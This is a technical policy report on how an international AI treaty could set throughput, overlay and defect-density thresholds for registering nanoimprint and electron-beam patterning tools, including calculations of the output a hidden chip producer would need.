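# Throughput and overlay thresholds for registering nanoimprint and electron-beam chipmaking tools

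## What a patterning tool does and why a registry needs a threshold

A patterning tool is a machine that forms one layer of a circuit pattern on a wafer, the thin disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Manufacturers make advanced chips, including the accelerators that train and run AI models, almost entirely with optical patterning tools, which project light through or off a mask. Nanoimprint tools instead press a patterned plate into a liquid that then hardens, and electron-beam tools draw the pattern directly. Both are on sale and can form very fine features, but manufacturers mostly use them for specialised work.

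An international agreement to limit AI would probably have to track the machines that make AI chips as well as the chips themselves. This is fairly easy for the most advanced optical tools, because one company makes them all. For nanoimprint and electron-beam tools, somebody has to decide which machines count, based on how fine a pattern they form, how fast they work, or a combination of the two. No published treaty proposal appears to settle this.

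### Building a chip in layers

ASML, the Dutch maker of optical patterning tools, describes in its 2025 annual report seven steps that make one layer. The factory deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive liquid called resist, prints the pattern into the resist, and bakes and develops the wafer to fix the pattern. Reactive gases then etch away the excess material, a beam of ions may tune the electrical properties of the silicon, and the factory strips off the remaining resist. These steps repeat for each layer. A finished wafer needs dozens of these cycles, and the whole process can take up to six months.

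Patterning is the third step. A layer pass is the patterning of one layer on one wafer, and a tool's throughput is the number of layer passes it completes in an hour. Toolmakers call this "wafers per hour", which can mislead a newcomer because it counts passes rather than finished wafers. If a design needed 50 passes and one tool with a throughput of 200 did them all, that tool would finish four wafers an hour.

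Resolution is the smallest feature a tool can form. It is not a strict limit, because a factory can split one dense layer into several coarser passes, which is called multiple patterning but takes longer. Tom's Hardware reports in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* that a chip of the "7-nanometre" generation (a trade name, not a measurement) takes up to 34 patterning steps with older optical tools and nine with the newest kind. A critical layer is one whose features are too fine or too tightly aligned for the older tools to pattern in a single pass.

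Each layer must also line up with the one below. Overlay is the error in that alignment, measured in nanometres and usually given as the mean plus three standard deviations, so nearly every point on the wafer has a smaller error than the quoted figure. The figure depends on which machines printed the two layers. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* product page gives 0.9 nm when the same machine prints both and 1.3 nm when two machines of that model print one each. The error is larger still between different kinds of tool. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* page gives 2.5 nm between that model and the company's extreme-ultraviolet machines, though this figure is for product wafers and so isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

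Factories accept the larger error because they rarely use one kind of tool for every layer of a wafer. Combining different kinds is called mix-and-match, and it is ordinary practice even at the leading edge. ASML (2026) announced with Intel that the chipmaker uses the newest optical machines only for select layers of some of its laptop processors. To be useful to someone evading a treaty, a nanoimprint or electron-beam tool would only have to print the critical layers of an accelerator and align them with layers printed by another machine. The relevant overlay figure for a registry is therefore the one between unlike tools.

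The last basic quantity is defect density, the number of faults per square centimetre that one layer pass adds. Faults accumulate, so thirty passes that each add 0.01 faults per square centimetre leave 0.3 per square centimetre on the finished wafer. A large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a fault. The share of chips that work is called the yield.

### Three ways to form a pattern

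In optical projection, light passes through a mask or reflects off it, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. The mask carries the whole pattern, so the tool can print a chip-sized field in one sweep, which makes it fast. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest printable feature as k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process. Deep-ultraviolet tools use 193 nm light and print features down to 38 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5 nm light. With a k₁ of about 0.32, the formula gives 13 nm for standard EUV machines (NA 0.33) and 8 nm for the newer "high-NA" machines (NA 0.55), matching the resolutions ASML advertises.

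A nanoimprint tool presses a template, a patterned quartz plate, into liquid resist. The liquid fills the recesses, ultraviolet light hardens it, and the template lifts away and moves to the next field. No lens forms the image, so the fineness of the pattern depends on how well the template was made. LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, gives a resolution of 15 nm or better for machines from Canon, the Japanese supplier. He names overlay as the method's general drawback and describes its uses as mainly niche. Contact also makes template flaws a problem, because the template is at the same scale as the finished circuit and the tool copies any flaw at full size onto every field it prints.

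Direct write uses neither a mask nor a template. The tool steers a beam of electrons across the wafer, switching it on and off, and the resist changes wherever the electrons land. The beam can be extremely narrow. LaPedus cites a machine from the supplier Raith with a resolution below 5 nm. But the beam has to write the pattern spot by spot, and a 300 mm wafer contains about 700 trillion 10 nm squares. This is slow, so chipmakers do not use single-beam writers for mainstream volume production, and the machines go to research laboratories, universities and makers of specialised devices. One remedy is to run many beams in parallel, as the American company Multibeam does.

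### What current optical scanners achieve

Any non-optical tool that a treaty might register must be compared with scanners, the optical machines that factories use now. Deep-ultraviolet scanners are the fastest, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page describes a model for layers just short of critical. The figures for standard EUV come from the trade journalist van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, and those for high-NA EUV come from van Gerven's *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025).

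| Scanner | Type | Resolution | Overlay | Throughput (layer passes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Fi | Deep ultraviolet | 38 nm | 2.5 nm | 330 |
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 13 nm | 1.1 nm | 160 |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 13 nm | 0.9 nm | over 220 |
| EXE:5200B | High-NA EUV | 8 nm | 0.7 nm | 175 |

The overlay figures in the first three rows are for two machines of the same model.

These throughputs are less certain than they look in the table. In December 2025 van Gerven listed 175 passes per hour among the specifications that the EXE:5200B had to meet in Intel's acceptance tests. Nine months later van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reported that the same model had reached 135 in acceptance testing. Van Gerven doesn't explain the difference in either article. One possible cause is dose, the light energy that each square centimetre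 of resist receives, since a higher dose means a longer exposure. The two EUV throughputs in the table are for a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, whereas ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* page rates the high-NA machine at 50. Comparing 220 with 175 therefore understates the newer machine's speed.

Stoppages also reduce daily output. High-NA machines in the field were available for work 84% of the time in July 2026, against a target of 90% by the end of the year. At 84% availability, a machine rated at 175 passes an hour completes about 3,500 a day, and one rated at 135 completes about 2,700. Deep-ultraviolet machines are more mature, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* page lists the latest at more than 6,000 wafers a day, an average of over 250 an hour. A treaty that used "wafers per hour" without fixing the dose or specifying a peak rate or a daily average would allow substantially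 different readings of the same limit.

### Why a treaty would register tools

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large AI training runs and move every group of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators) into monitored sites. The ban works only while the coalition knows where the chips are, including the new ones that factories keep making.

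Under Article VI, a technical body coordinates the monitoring of plants that make AI chips and of "key inputs to chip production". The monitoring is meant to track every new chip until it is installed in a declared site, and to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips stops. Tools matter for the second purpose because inspectors at known factories will learn nothing about an undeclared one, which would still have to obtain patterning machines.

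Under the draft, sales of AI chips between member states carry a presumption of approval, but sales of the equipment that makes them need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China. That decision follows an assessment of whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for equipment by how long it lasts, since an AI chip is used for a few years while a factory can go on supplying chips for many. They worry most about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry as a member and then withdraws.

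The draft's only register, in Article V, covers chips. Each member must list its chip clusters by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number, and update the list at least every 90 days. The draft has no matching list of tools, but the coalition would probably need one to track equipment transfers, so adding a tool register would be a modest extension of the proposal.

It is much less clear what such a register would contain. Article II defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. Its first example is lithography, the industry's word for patterning, but it gives no figure for resolution, overlay or speed. Scher and colleagues leave the fuller list to an unwritten annex. Their commentary on Article VI gives one example of a key input, EUV machines, which are an easy case because only ASML makes them and each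 costs $180 million or more. The draft does not specify which nanoimprint or electron-beam tools count.

The phrase "used to fabricate" can be read in two ways, and neither would help an inspector much. If it refers to present use, the definition leaves out a nanoimprint tool that makes memory chips until its owner starts using it to make AI accelerators. If it refers to the type of machine, the definition covers every electron-beam writer in a university physics department. The choice matters because members can move equipment for other advanced chips freely among themselves, while equipment for AI chips needs the agreement of Washington and Beijing. The draft sets a numerical threshold for "advanced" chips, at the 28-nanometre generation, but it applies to the chips rather than to the machines that make them.

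Scher and colleagues argue that quantitative caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, and they cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The same reasoning applies to a tool registry. The alternative in arms control is to define equipment by purpose, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the phrase "especially designed or prepared", but that works for a machine with one use, and an electron-beam writer has dozens. Scher and colleagues also call their own numbers guesses and let the technical body propose changes to definitions, so a registration threshold for tools (a measured property, and the value at which a tool must go on the register) could start out provisional.

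Resolution is a poor basis for a threshold outside optics, although the industry ranks optical tools by it and the finest of those are also the scarcest and most expensive. The Raith writer, at under 5 nm, draws finer features than ASML's best scanner, yet it could hardly supply a factory. A rule that registered every tool with a resolution of 15 nm or better would include the Raith writer but might well miss Multibeam's newest machine, which LaPedus credits with ten times the productivity of a single-beam writer but a resolution of only "30nm and below". Coarse tools can also make fine features if their owner accepts slower production. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips by multiple patterning on deep-ultraviolet scanners, whose single-pass limit is 38 nm.

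A speed test sorts these machines more sensibly, but it applies to one machine at a time, and an owner can pool several slow ones. Thirty-five writers that each complete five passes an hour match the specified rate of one EXE:5200B. Buying 35 such specialised machines would attract notice, though perhaps not if the purchases were spread over several years and laboratories.

A tool's speed can also change after delivery. ASML has raised the output of the NXE:3800E from 220 passes an hour to 230 and plans to reach 400 by 2031, according to DIGITIMES's *ASML expands Taiwan hiring and operations to meet advanced chip demand*. The company also sells packages that upgrade any of its NXT deep-ultraviolet scanners to the latest technology. Multibeam's machine has room for up to three writing chambers. A tool that is below the threshold when inspectors measure it could be above it a year later, with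 no sale or transfer for the coalition to notice.

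## How many wafers per hour a treaty would care about

A speed threshold for patterning tools has to start from the number of undeclared accelerators a year that negotiators can tolerate. If they can tolerate a few hundred, the agreement can ignore slower machines that a stricter one would have to cover. Once they have picked a number, they can calculate the throughput from it, although several of the other inputs are uncertain. The throughputs below are calculated from published and assumed inputs.

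### Which volumes matter

The lowest candidate is the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites in the draft by Scher and colleagues, who based it on how long prohibited training would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations, where the draft's monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. The limit works for a cluster of chips but not for a tool, because one wafer holds about 60 dies (the individual pieces of silicon) of the H100's size and would supply nearly twice the limit even if half of them failed. A tool could take almost two weeks over each critical layer and still finish that wafer within a year.

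The size of cluster that inspectors might fail to find is a better guide. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They say it is unclear whether inspectors could find one with 1,000, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how each size would look from outside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plant that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

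Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 on one open study of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They also assume at first that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, they think inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000.

Other proposals give numbers in the same range. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in eight of them, two of which restrict a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require a licence for clusters that run at 10¹⁷ operations per second or more and prohibit those above 10¹⁹. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets both limits ten times higher. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ half-precision operations per second. If the proposals count operations in the same way, Miotti's limits come to roughly 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents,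 and Aguirre's to 1,000 and 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use more loosely, as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

Clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 accelerators therefore cover most of the sizes of concern in the literature. The most natural reference point is 10,000, because smaller data centres may go undetected and a treaty then has to rely more on controlling the supply of chips. A tool's output is a rate, however, so a machine that supplies 2,000 accelerators a year fills a cluster of 10,000 in five years. The short working life of AI chips limits this build-up, but preventing a cluster of 10,000 from being assembled over three years would still require detecting production of about 3,300 accelerators a year.

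Planned output at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gives an idea of industrial scale. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that the company planned to raise output of its Ascend line to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026. According to IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, that projection includes dies Huawei already had in stock, so not all of them would have to come from new wafers. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated 2026 production at 1.5 million finished chips, or about 3 million dies, since the Ascend models in that estimate have two dies each. The target of 1.6 million is best read as an order of magnitude.

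The other comparison is with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A secret production line making 10,000 a year would need 66 years to match the median. A tool register would add little until an agreement had largely stopped the smuggling.

Koopmanschap and Barten go further and judge that secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. They expect this barrier to weaken as smaller volumes of chips become a concern, and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment to compensate. They also rely on the concentration of the supply chain, including ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. A capable nanoimprint or electron-beam tool would get around that monopoly, although its owner would still need the rest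 of a factory.

### From accelerators to layer passes

The throughput that a given volume requires is:

**throughput = (accelerators per year × critical-layer passes per wafer) ÷ (good dies per wafer × productive hours per year)**

Dividing the number of accelerators by the good dies per wafer gives the number of wafers. Multiplying that by the passes per wafer gives the total passes for the year, and dividing by the year's operating hours gives the rate in wafers per hour. The formula assumes one die per accelerator, as in the H100, and mix-and-match production, in which the non-optical tool patterns only the critical layers.

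The die area used here is 814 mm², the same as the H100's and close to the maximum, which Epoch AI puts at about 850 mm². By area alone, a 300 mm wafer would fit 87 such dies, but the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular, so some are lost at the edge. A standard approximation leaves 63, rounded down here to 60. The assumption that half of them work, leaving 30, has no direct source.

The calculation also assumes 20 critical-layer passes, a number that published figures constrain. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, states that a modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 patterning steps. About a dozen layers are critical, and older deep-ultraviolet machines must print each of them two to four times. A non-optical tool fine enough to print each critical layer in one pass would need about 12 passes, and one that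 had to print each layer twice would need about 24.

Productive hours are the least well supported input. The 6,100 hours used here are about 70% of the year. The 84% availability of high-NA scanners in July 2026 would give 7,400 hours, but an available machine may still be idle for lack of wafers.

| Accelerators per year | Wafers per year | Required throughput (layer passes per hour) | Time per pass |
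|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.11 | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 333 | 1.1 | 55 minutes |
| 100,000 | 3,333 | 11 | 5½ minutes |
| 1,600,000 | 53,333 | 175 | 21 seconds |

A tool that takes 55 minutes to print one layer on one wafer runs at less than 1% of the rated speed of ASML's high-NA scanner. No commercial factory would want it for volume production, but it could still print the critical layers of 10,000 accelerators a year.

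This is because 10,000 accelerators need only 333 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's AI chips, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that rate, SMIC could start 333 wafers in five to six hours. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives a much lower figure for all of China, under 20,000 wafers, presumably also a month. Even at that rate, 333 wafers would take about half a day.

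The remaining layers would hardly slow a secret producer. If each wafer needs another 60 passes on optical machines, 333 wafers need about 20,000 passes. One older deep-ultraviolet scanner, rated at 330 passes an hour, could complete them in about 60 hours and would be idle for most of the year.

The last row of the table uses the H100's die size for Huawei's dies. Huawei's are smaller, at about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C and 400 mm² in the newer 950, so more fit on a wafer. With the other assumptions unchanged, 1.6 million dies would need about 130 passes an hour at 665 mm² and 73 at 400 mm². One leading scanner could in principle handle the critical layers for the entire target.

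### Which assumptions matter most

The next table keeps the volume at 10,000 accelerators a year and the hours at 6,100, and varies the passes and the yield. With twelve passes, the tool prints each critical layer once. Forty passes is slightly more than the number needed to print each of a dozen layers three times. The eighty-pass case is for an owner with no optical machines, who has to make every layer on the non-optical tool.

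| Critical-layer passes per wafer | 80% of dies work | 50% work | 20% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 80 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 10.9 |

The 20% column is close to what outsiders have reported for SMIC. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies for a yield of about 20% on the 7-nanometre process, counting only fully functional chips. The American Enterprise Institute gives "as low as 20 percent" for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process works for a phone processor but expects low yields on the much larger dies of data-centre chips. These reports all concern optical production by an experienced manufacturer, and a new non-optical process could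 well have lower yields.

Over these ranges, the number of passes affects the required throughput more than yield does. Going from 12 to 80 passes raises the requirement almost sevenfold, while a fall in yield from 80% to 20% raises it fourfold. Running the tool every hour of the year would lower it by only 30%. Yield could matter more for an immature tool, because it can fall far below 20%. If only 2% of dies worked, the owner would need 27 passes an hour for 10,000 accelerators, even with 20 passes per wafer. Each extra pass also adds faults, which lowers yield.

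Assuming that evaders will have poor yields raises the threshold, and a register designed that way would miss a competent producer. A cautious treaty would therefore use the figure at the top left of the table, 0.4 passes an hour, although this would put more research machines on the register. The choice of production volume affects the threshold more than the engineering assumptions do. The whole table spans a factor of 27, whereas moving from 1,000 accelerators a year to 100,000 changes the threshold a hundredfold.

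Good logic dies must also be joined to memory, a step called packaging, to make an accelerator. Wccftech reports the same think tank's estimate that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs survive packaging. A similar loss would raise every figure in the table by a third. Memory may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that most leading accelerators use, will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. A secret producer might print dies at the rates above but be unable to use most of them. The formula would then overstate the number of working accelerators, which is the safer error for a treaty.

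### Counting computing power instead of chips

The calculation so far treats every accelerator as equal to an H100, but accelerators differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. A treaty that counted chips would badly overrate Huawei's output and give producers a reason to put more computing power into each chip.

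Scher and colleagues avoid this by defining an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. They also express it as a "total processing performance" of 15,840, which multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operand. In the throughput formula, H100-equivalents per year then replace accelerators per year, and the number of good dies per wafer is multiplied by the H100-equivalents per die.

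Resolution affects that last number. A coarser process fits fewer transistors into the same area, so each die computes less and the owner needs more wafers. SMIC's best process in mass production has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips has 224 million. If computing power were proportional to density, a tool limited to the coarser process would have to process about twice as many wafers per hour to deliver the same total computing power.

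The Ascend 950's two dies have a combined area of 800 mm², almost the same as the H100's single die, but deliver roughly half its performance. A wafer holds about 140 of these smaller dies. If half work, they make 35 chips, worth about 17.5 H100-equivalents, compared with 30 for a wafer of H100 dies. Producing 10,000 H100-equivalents a year would take 1.9 passes an hour instead of 1.1. The increase is a little under twofold because small dies waste less of the wafer's edge. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for their better yield, according to Epoch AI.

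The best current designs lower the required throughput. Nvidia's 2026 output averages 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip. If each chip has two dies of about the H100's size, one die is worth nearly two H100-equivalents, and the throughput required for 10,000 H100-equivalents falls to slightly under 0.6 wafers per hour. Only part of this advantage comes from finer patterning. Epoch AI attributes the gap between Nvidia and Huawei to clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units as well as density. H100-equivalents also measure theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably lowers what its chips achieve in use.

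The owner of a coarse tool can either accept a less dense chip or keep the density through multiple patterning. If the smallest feature is twice as wide in both directions, a quarter as many transistors fit in the same area, and on the simple density rule 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 4.4 passes an hour. Multiple patterning instead raises the number of passes in the formula. Doubling that number from 20 to 40 raises the requirement to 2.2 passes an hour, as would halving the computing power of each die, although the extra passes demand more accurate alignment. In either case, poor resolution raises the speed at which a tool becomes worrying. But even 4.4 passes an hour is slow for a chipmaking machine, so only a very coarse tool could safely be excluded because of its resolution.

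### Adding up the tools at a site

The throughputs above are totals, which an owner can reach by pooling slow machines. A site's total is the sum of each tool's passes per hour, weighted by the hours it runs. If a treaty registered every tool that completes at least one pass an hour, ten machines at 0.9 would each stay off the register but together complete nine passes an hour, enough for about 82,000 accelerators a year on the original assumptions. The same rule would require registration of a laboratory tool that completes 1.2 passes an hour but runs for only 500 hours a year, enough for 900 accelerators.

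A per-tool threshold sets the minimum number of machines an evader has to buy. Making 10,000 accelerators a year takes 11 tools that each complete 0.1 passes an hour, or 110 tools that each complete 0.01. Lowering the threshold therefore makes evasion more expensive and more conspicuous, but can't rule it out.

The specification of a single scanner does not show how many wafers a fleet could produce. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners, the most capable deep-ultraviolet type, in 2024. It puts each machine's maximum at 2.4 million passes a year, assuming 275 an hour without stopping, so 90 machines could complete 216 million. A 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 passes once the repeated critical layers are included, so the fleet could finish about two million wafers a year. The institute's own estimate is "several million",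 which would require other machines to print some of the less demanding layers. Both figures far exceed the roughly 53,000 wafers in the table's industrial case.

Adding up tools by site also requires a definition of a site. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings that work as one factory, joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them on an automated track. American export rules treated them as two factories and restricted only one. At the volumes considered here, a producer wouldn't need a bridge. The 333 wafers behind 10,000 accelerators would fit in 14 standard carriers of 25, which could be driven from one town to another between layers. Adding up tools by owner instead of by address would catch that arrangement, provided inspectors could establish who owned the machines.

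## How much misalignment and how many defects a large AI chip can tolerate

The number of working chips a tool can produce depends on its throughput, how accurately it aligns each layer, and how many defects it adds. The calculations above mostly assumed that half the dies on a wafer work. For an H100-sized die and 20 passes, this requires each pass to add no more than about 0.004 defects per square centimetre. A chip of the H100's generation also needs an overlay error of roughly 3.5 nm or less. A producer can tolerate far more defects by redesigning the chip or discarding more dies, but the overlay limit is much harder to avoid.

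### What misalignment does to a circuit

A chip's transistors are in the silicon, with several layers of metal wiring above them. Small vertical metal plugs called vias connect one layer of wires to the next. A via that lands off-centre may barely touch its own wire, leaving a weak or broken connection, or it may touch the neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit. Mack, Singh and Gstrein (2024) point out in *Modeling Edge Placement Error Performance of EUV and DSA Multipatterning Processes* that a larger via makes breaks less likely but shorts more likely, so changing the via's size does not solve the problem.

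Cuts are also sensitive to misalignment. Factories often make the finest wires by forming a regular array of parallel lines and then cutting out short sections in a separate pass. A misplaced cut may leave part of the line intact, so two wires that should be separate stay connected. It may also cut into the next line.

Overlay is only one reason why an edge ends up in the wrong place, because the widths of lines and vias vary too. Engineers combine these effects in the edge placement error, the distance between where an edge is and where the design puts it. For a via next to a neighbouring wire, Mack and colleagues start from the gap between them:

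**gap = pitch − ½ × (via width + wire width) − misalignment**

Pitch is the distance from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next, and half-pitch, the usual measure of fineness, is half of that. If the gap falls to zero, the via touches the wrong wire. Each term varies randomly, so the gap has a standard deviation σ:

**σ² = ¼ × (σ²via + σ²wire) + σ²overlay**

The first two terms on the right are the variation in width, and the third is the variation in relative position. Width has a smaller effect because widening a feature moves each edge by only half the increase, whereas a misalignment moves the whole feature. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) cites simulations in which overlay takes up 40% of the permitted edge placement error and line-edge roughness takes up 25%.

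Mack and Adel (2023) apply the same method to a cut at a pitch of 28 nm, typical of the industry's 5-nanometre generation, in *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*. The lines are 14 nm wide and the cut is 28 nm wide, leaving 7 nm to spare on each side. They allow one cut in a million to fail. If the random placement error has a standard deviation of 0.8 nm, the average misalignment can be up to about 1.7 nm either way, a total range of 3.5 nm. The range shrinks to 2 nm at a standard deviation of 1.0 nm, and to 0.5 nm at 1.2 nm.

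Failures rise steeply outside that range. With a random error of 1.0 nm, the formula gives roughly one failure per million cuts at an average misalignment of 1 nm, 33 per million at 2 nm and 700 per million at 3 nm. At the density of SMIC's best process, a large die of 814 mm² holds about 92 billion transistors. If the design has one cut for every ten transistors, a rate of 33 per million means about 300,000 failed cuts on every die.

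Even one failure per million would leave about 9,000 failures on each die, which is too many for an accelerator. Mack and colleagues use a limit of one in ten billion in their 2024 paper. If the cut in the earlier example had to meet that limit, even the smallest of the three random errors would leave no room for average misalignment. A manufacturer of large dies therefore has to reduce random variation as well as align accurately.

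Finer patterns tolerate even less misalignment. For vias on wires at an 18 nm pitch, Mack and colleagues calculate an allowable range of 2.5 nm with ordinary EUV patterning and 4.0 nm when a self-organising polymer film smooths the lines. They expect very low yields from the ordinary process if misalignment reaches 1.5 nm in either direction.

### The overlay each generation needs

Toolmakers usually rely on simpler rules. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* (Sreenivasan, 2017) requires overlay to be less than a quarter of the smallest half-pitch. Some critical layers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, have a tighter limit of 15 to 20% of the half-pitch, or 2.1 to 2.8 nm at a half-pitch of 14 nm, according to *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces* (Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues,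 2024).

These rules apply to a chip's real pitch, not its generation name. For example, the wires of a 7-nanometre chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nm. The table applies both rules to the tightest metal wiring.

| Generation | Pitch | Half-pitch | Overlay at 25% of half-pitch | Overlay at 15–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-nanometre | 90 nm | 45 nm | 11 nm | 6.8–9.0 nm |
| 7-nanometre | 40 nm | 20 nm | 5.0 nm | 3.0–4.0 nm |
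| 5-nanometre | 28 nm | 14 nm | 3.5 nm | 2.1–2.8 nm |
| 3-nanometre | 24 nm | 12 nm | 3.0 nm | 1.8–2.4 nm |

Chen's *Application-Specific Lithography* (2023) gives the pitch for the 5-nanometre generation, which includes the H100. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2022) gives the half-pitch for the 3-nanometre generation. The 7-nanometre pitch is a typical value, and the 28-nanometre pitch is an estimate between the 112 nm and 80 nm of the neighbouring generations. Pitches differ by a few nanometres between manufacturers, and some other layers, such as the fins that form the transistors, can have a tighter pitch than the wiring.

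Leading manufacturers work to the stricter rule. Jan Mulkens of ASML told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that they achieve 2 to 2.5 nm on product wafers. The quarter rule is a better guide to the overlay error an evader could tolerate, and it roughly agrees with the calculation by Mack and Adel. In their standard case, the random overlay error has a standard deviation of 0.8 nm, and an average error of about 0.9 nm is tolerable. The mean plus three standard deviations is then 3.3 nm, compared with 3.5 nm from the quarter rule. But their calculation assumes that one failed cut in a million is acceptable, so 3.5 nm is a generous limit for a large die.

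By 2017, Canon's nanoimprint tool had achieved 4 nm overlay against an optical layer. By the same rule, that would be good enough for 7-nanometre wiring but not for 5-nanometre wiring.

Some manufacturing techniques loosen these limits. In a fully self-aligned via, the factory adds a second insulating material, which resists the etching gas, between the wires. The tool can then print a hole wider than the via, and the etch still opens it only above the correct wire. IEEE expects the industry to need this technique once the pitch shrinks to 20 nm. An evader could use it at larger pitches to compensate for a poorly aligned tool, but would need deposition and etching equipment advanced enough to treat neighbouring materials differently.

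### From defects to yield

The simplest yield model assumes that faults fall at random and that a single fault ruins a die. The share of dies with no faults is then:

**Y = exp(−A × D × L)**

A is the area of the die in square centimetres, D is the defect density of each pass, and L is the number of passes. Their product is the average number of faults per die. This is called the Poisson model, after the probability distribution it uses.

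An 814 mm² (8.14 cm²) die made in 20 passes, each adding 0.01 faults per square centimetre, has an average of 1.6 faults, and about 20% of dies have none. At 0.001 faults per square centimetre in each pass, the average falls to 0.16 and 85% of dies work. At 0.1, it rises to 16 and about one die in 12 million works.

Sreenivasan says logic chips, which include AI accelerators, need fewer than 0.01 faults per square centimetre, while 1 to 10 is acceptable for memory. The logic figure is adequate for small chips. At 0.01, a 1 cm² phone processor would have a yield of 82%, four times that of the large die. TechInsights's contrast between phone processors and data-centre dies at SMIC fits this pattern.

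The 50% yield assumed earlier allows at most 0.0043 faults per square centimetre. The actual limit is lower, because the formula includes only faults from passes on the non-optical tool, and the optical passes, etching and deposition also add faults.

### Smaller dies, spare circuits and fewer passes

The formula multiplies area by the number of passes, so cutting either to a quarter allows four times as many defects for the same yield. The next table shows the effect.

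| Design | 0.001 faults/cm² per pass | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 814 mm² die, 20 passes | 85% | 20% | under 0.0001% | none |
| One 814 mm² die, 5 passes | 96% | 67% | 1.7% | none |
| Four 204 mm² dies, 20 passes | 96% | 67% | 1.7% | none |
| Sixteen 51 mm² dies, 20 passes | 99% | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| Sixteen 51 mm² dies, 5 passes | over 99% | 97% | 78% | 8% |

The percentages are for individual dies, and smaller dies help only if the factory tests them before assembly. If it joined four untested dies that each had a 67% chance of working, all four would work 20% of the time, the same as for one large die. Testing lets the factory discard one small faulty die instead of a whole accelerator.

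Splitting the chip into sixteen dies makes even a tool with a fairly high defect density useful. A wafer holds about 1,300 dies of 51 mm². At 0.1 faults per square centimetre, roughly 470 of them would work, enough for 29 accelerators. That nearly matches the 30 large dies per wafer assumed earlier, even though this tool has more than twenty times the defect density. A register that left out tools above Sreenivasan's limit of 0.01 would miss this tool.

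Splitting the chip into smaller dies has drawbacks. Links between dies use area and power, and each join can fail. If 98% of joins succeed, only 72% of sixteen-die packages survive assembly, which leaves about 21 accelerators per wafer. The producer also needs an advanced packaging line, which inspectors could look for separately.

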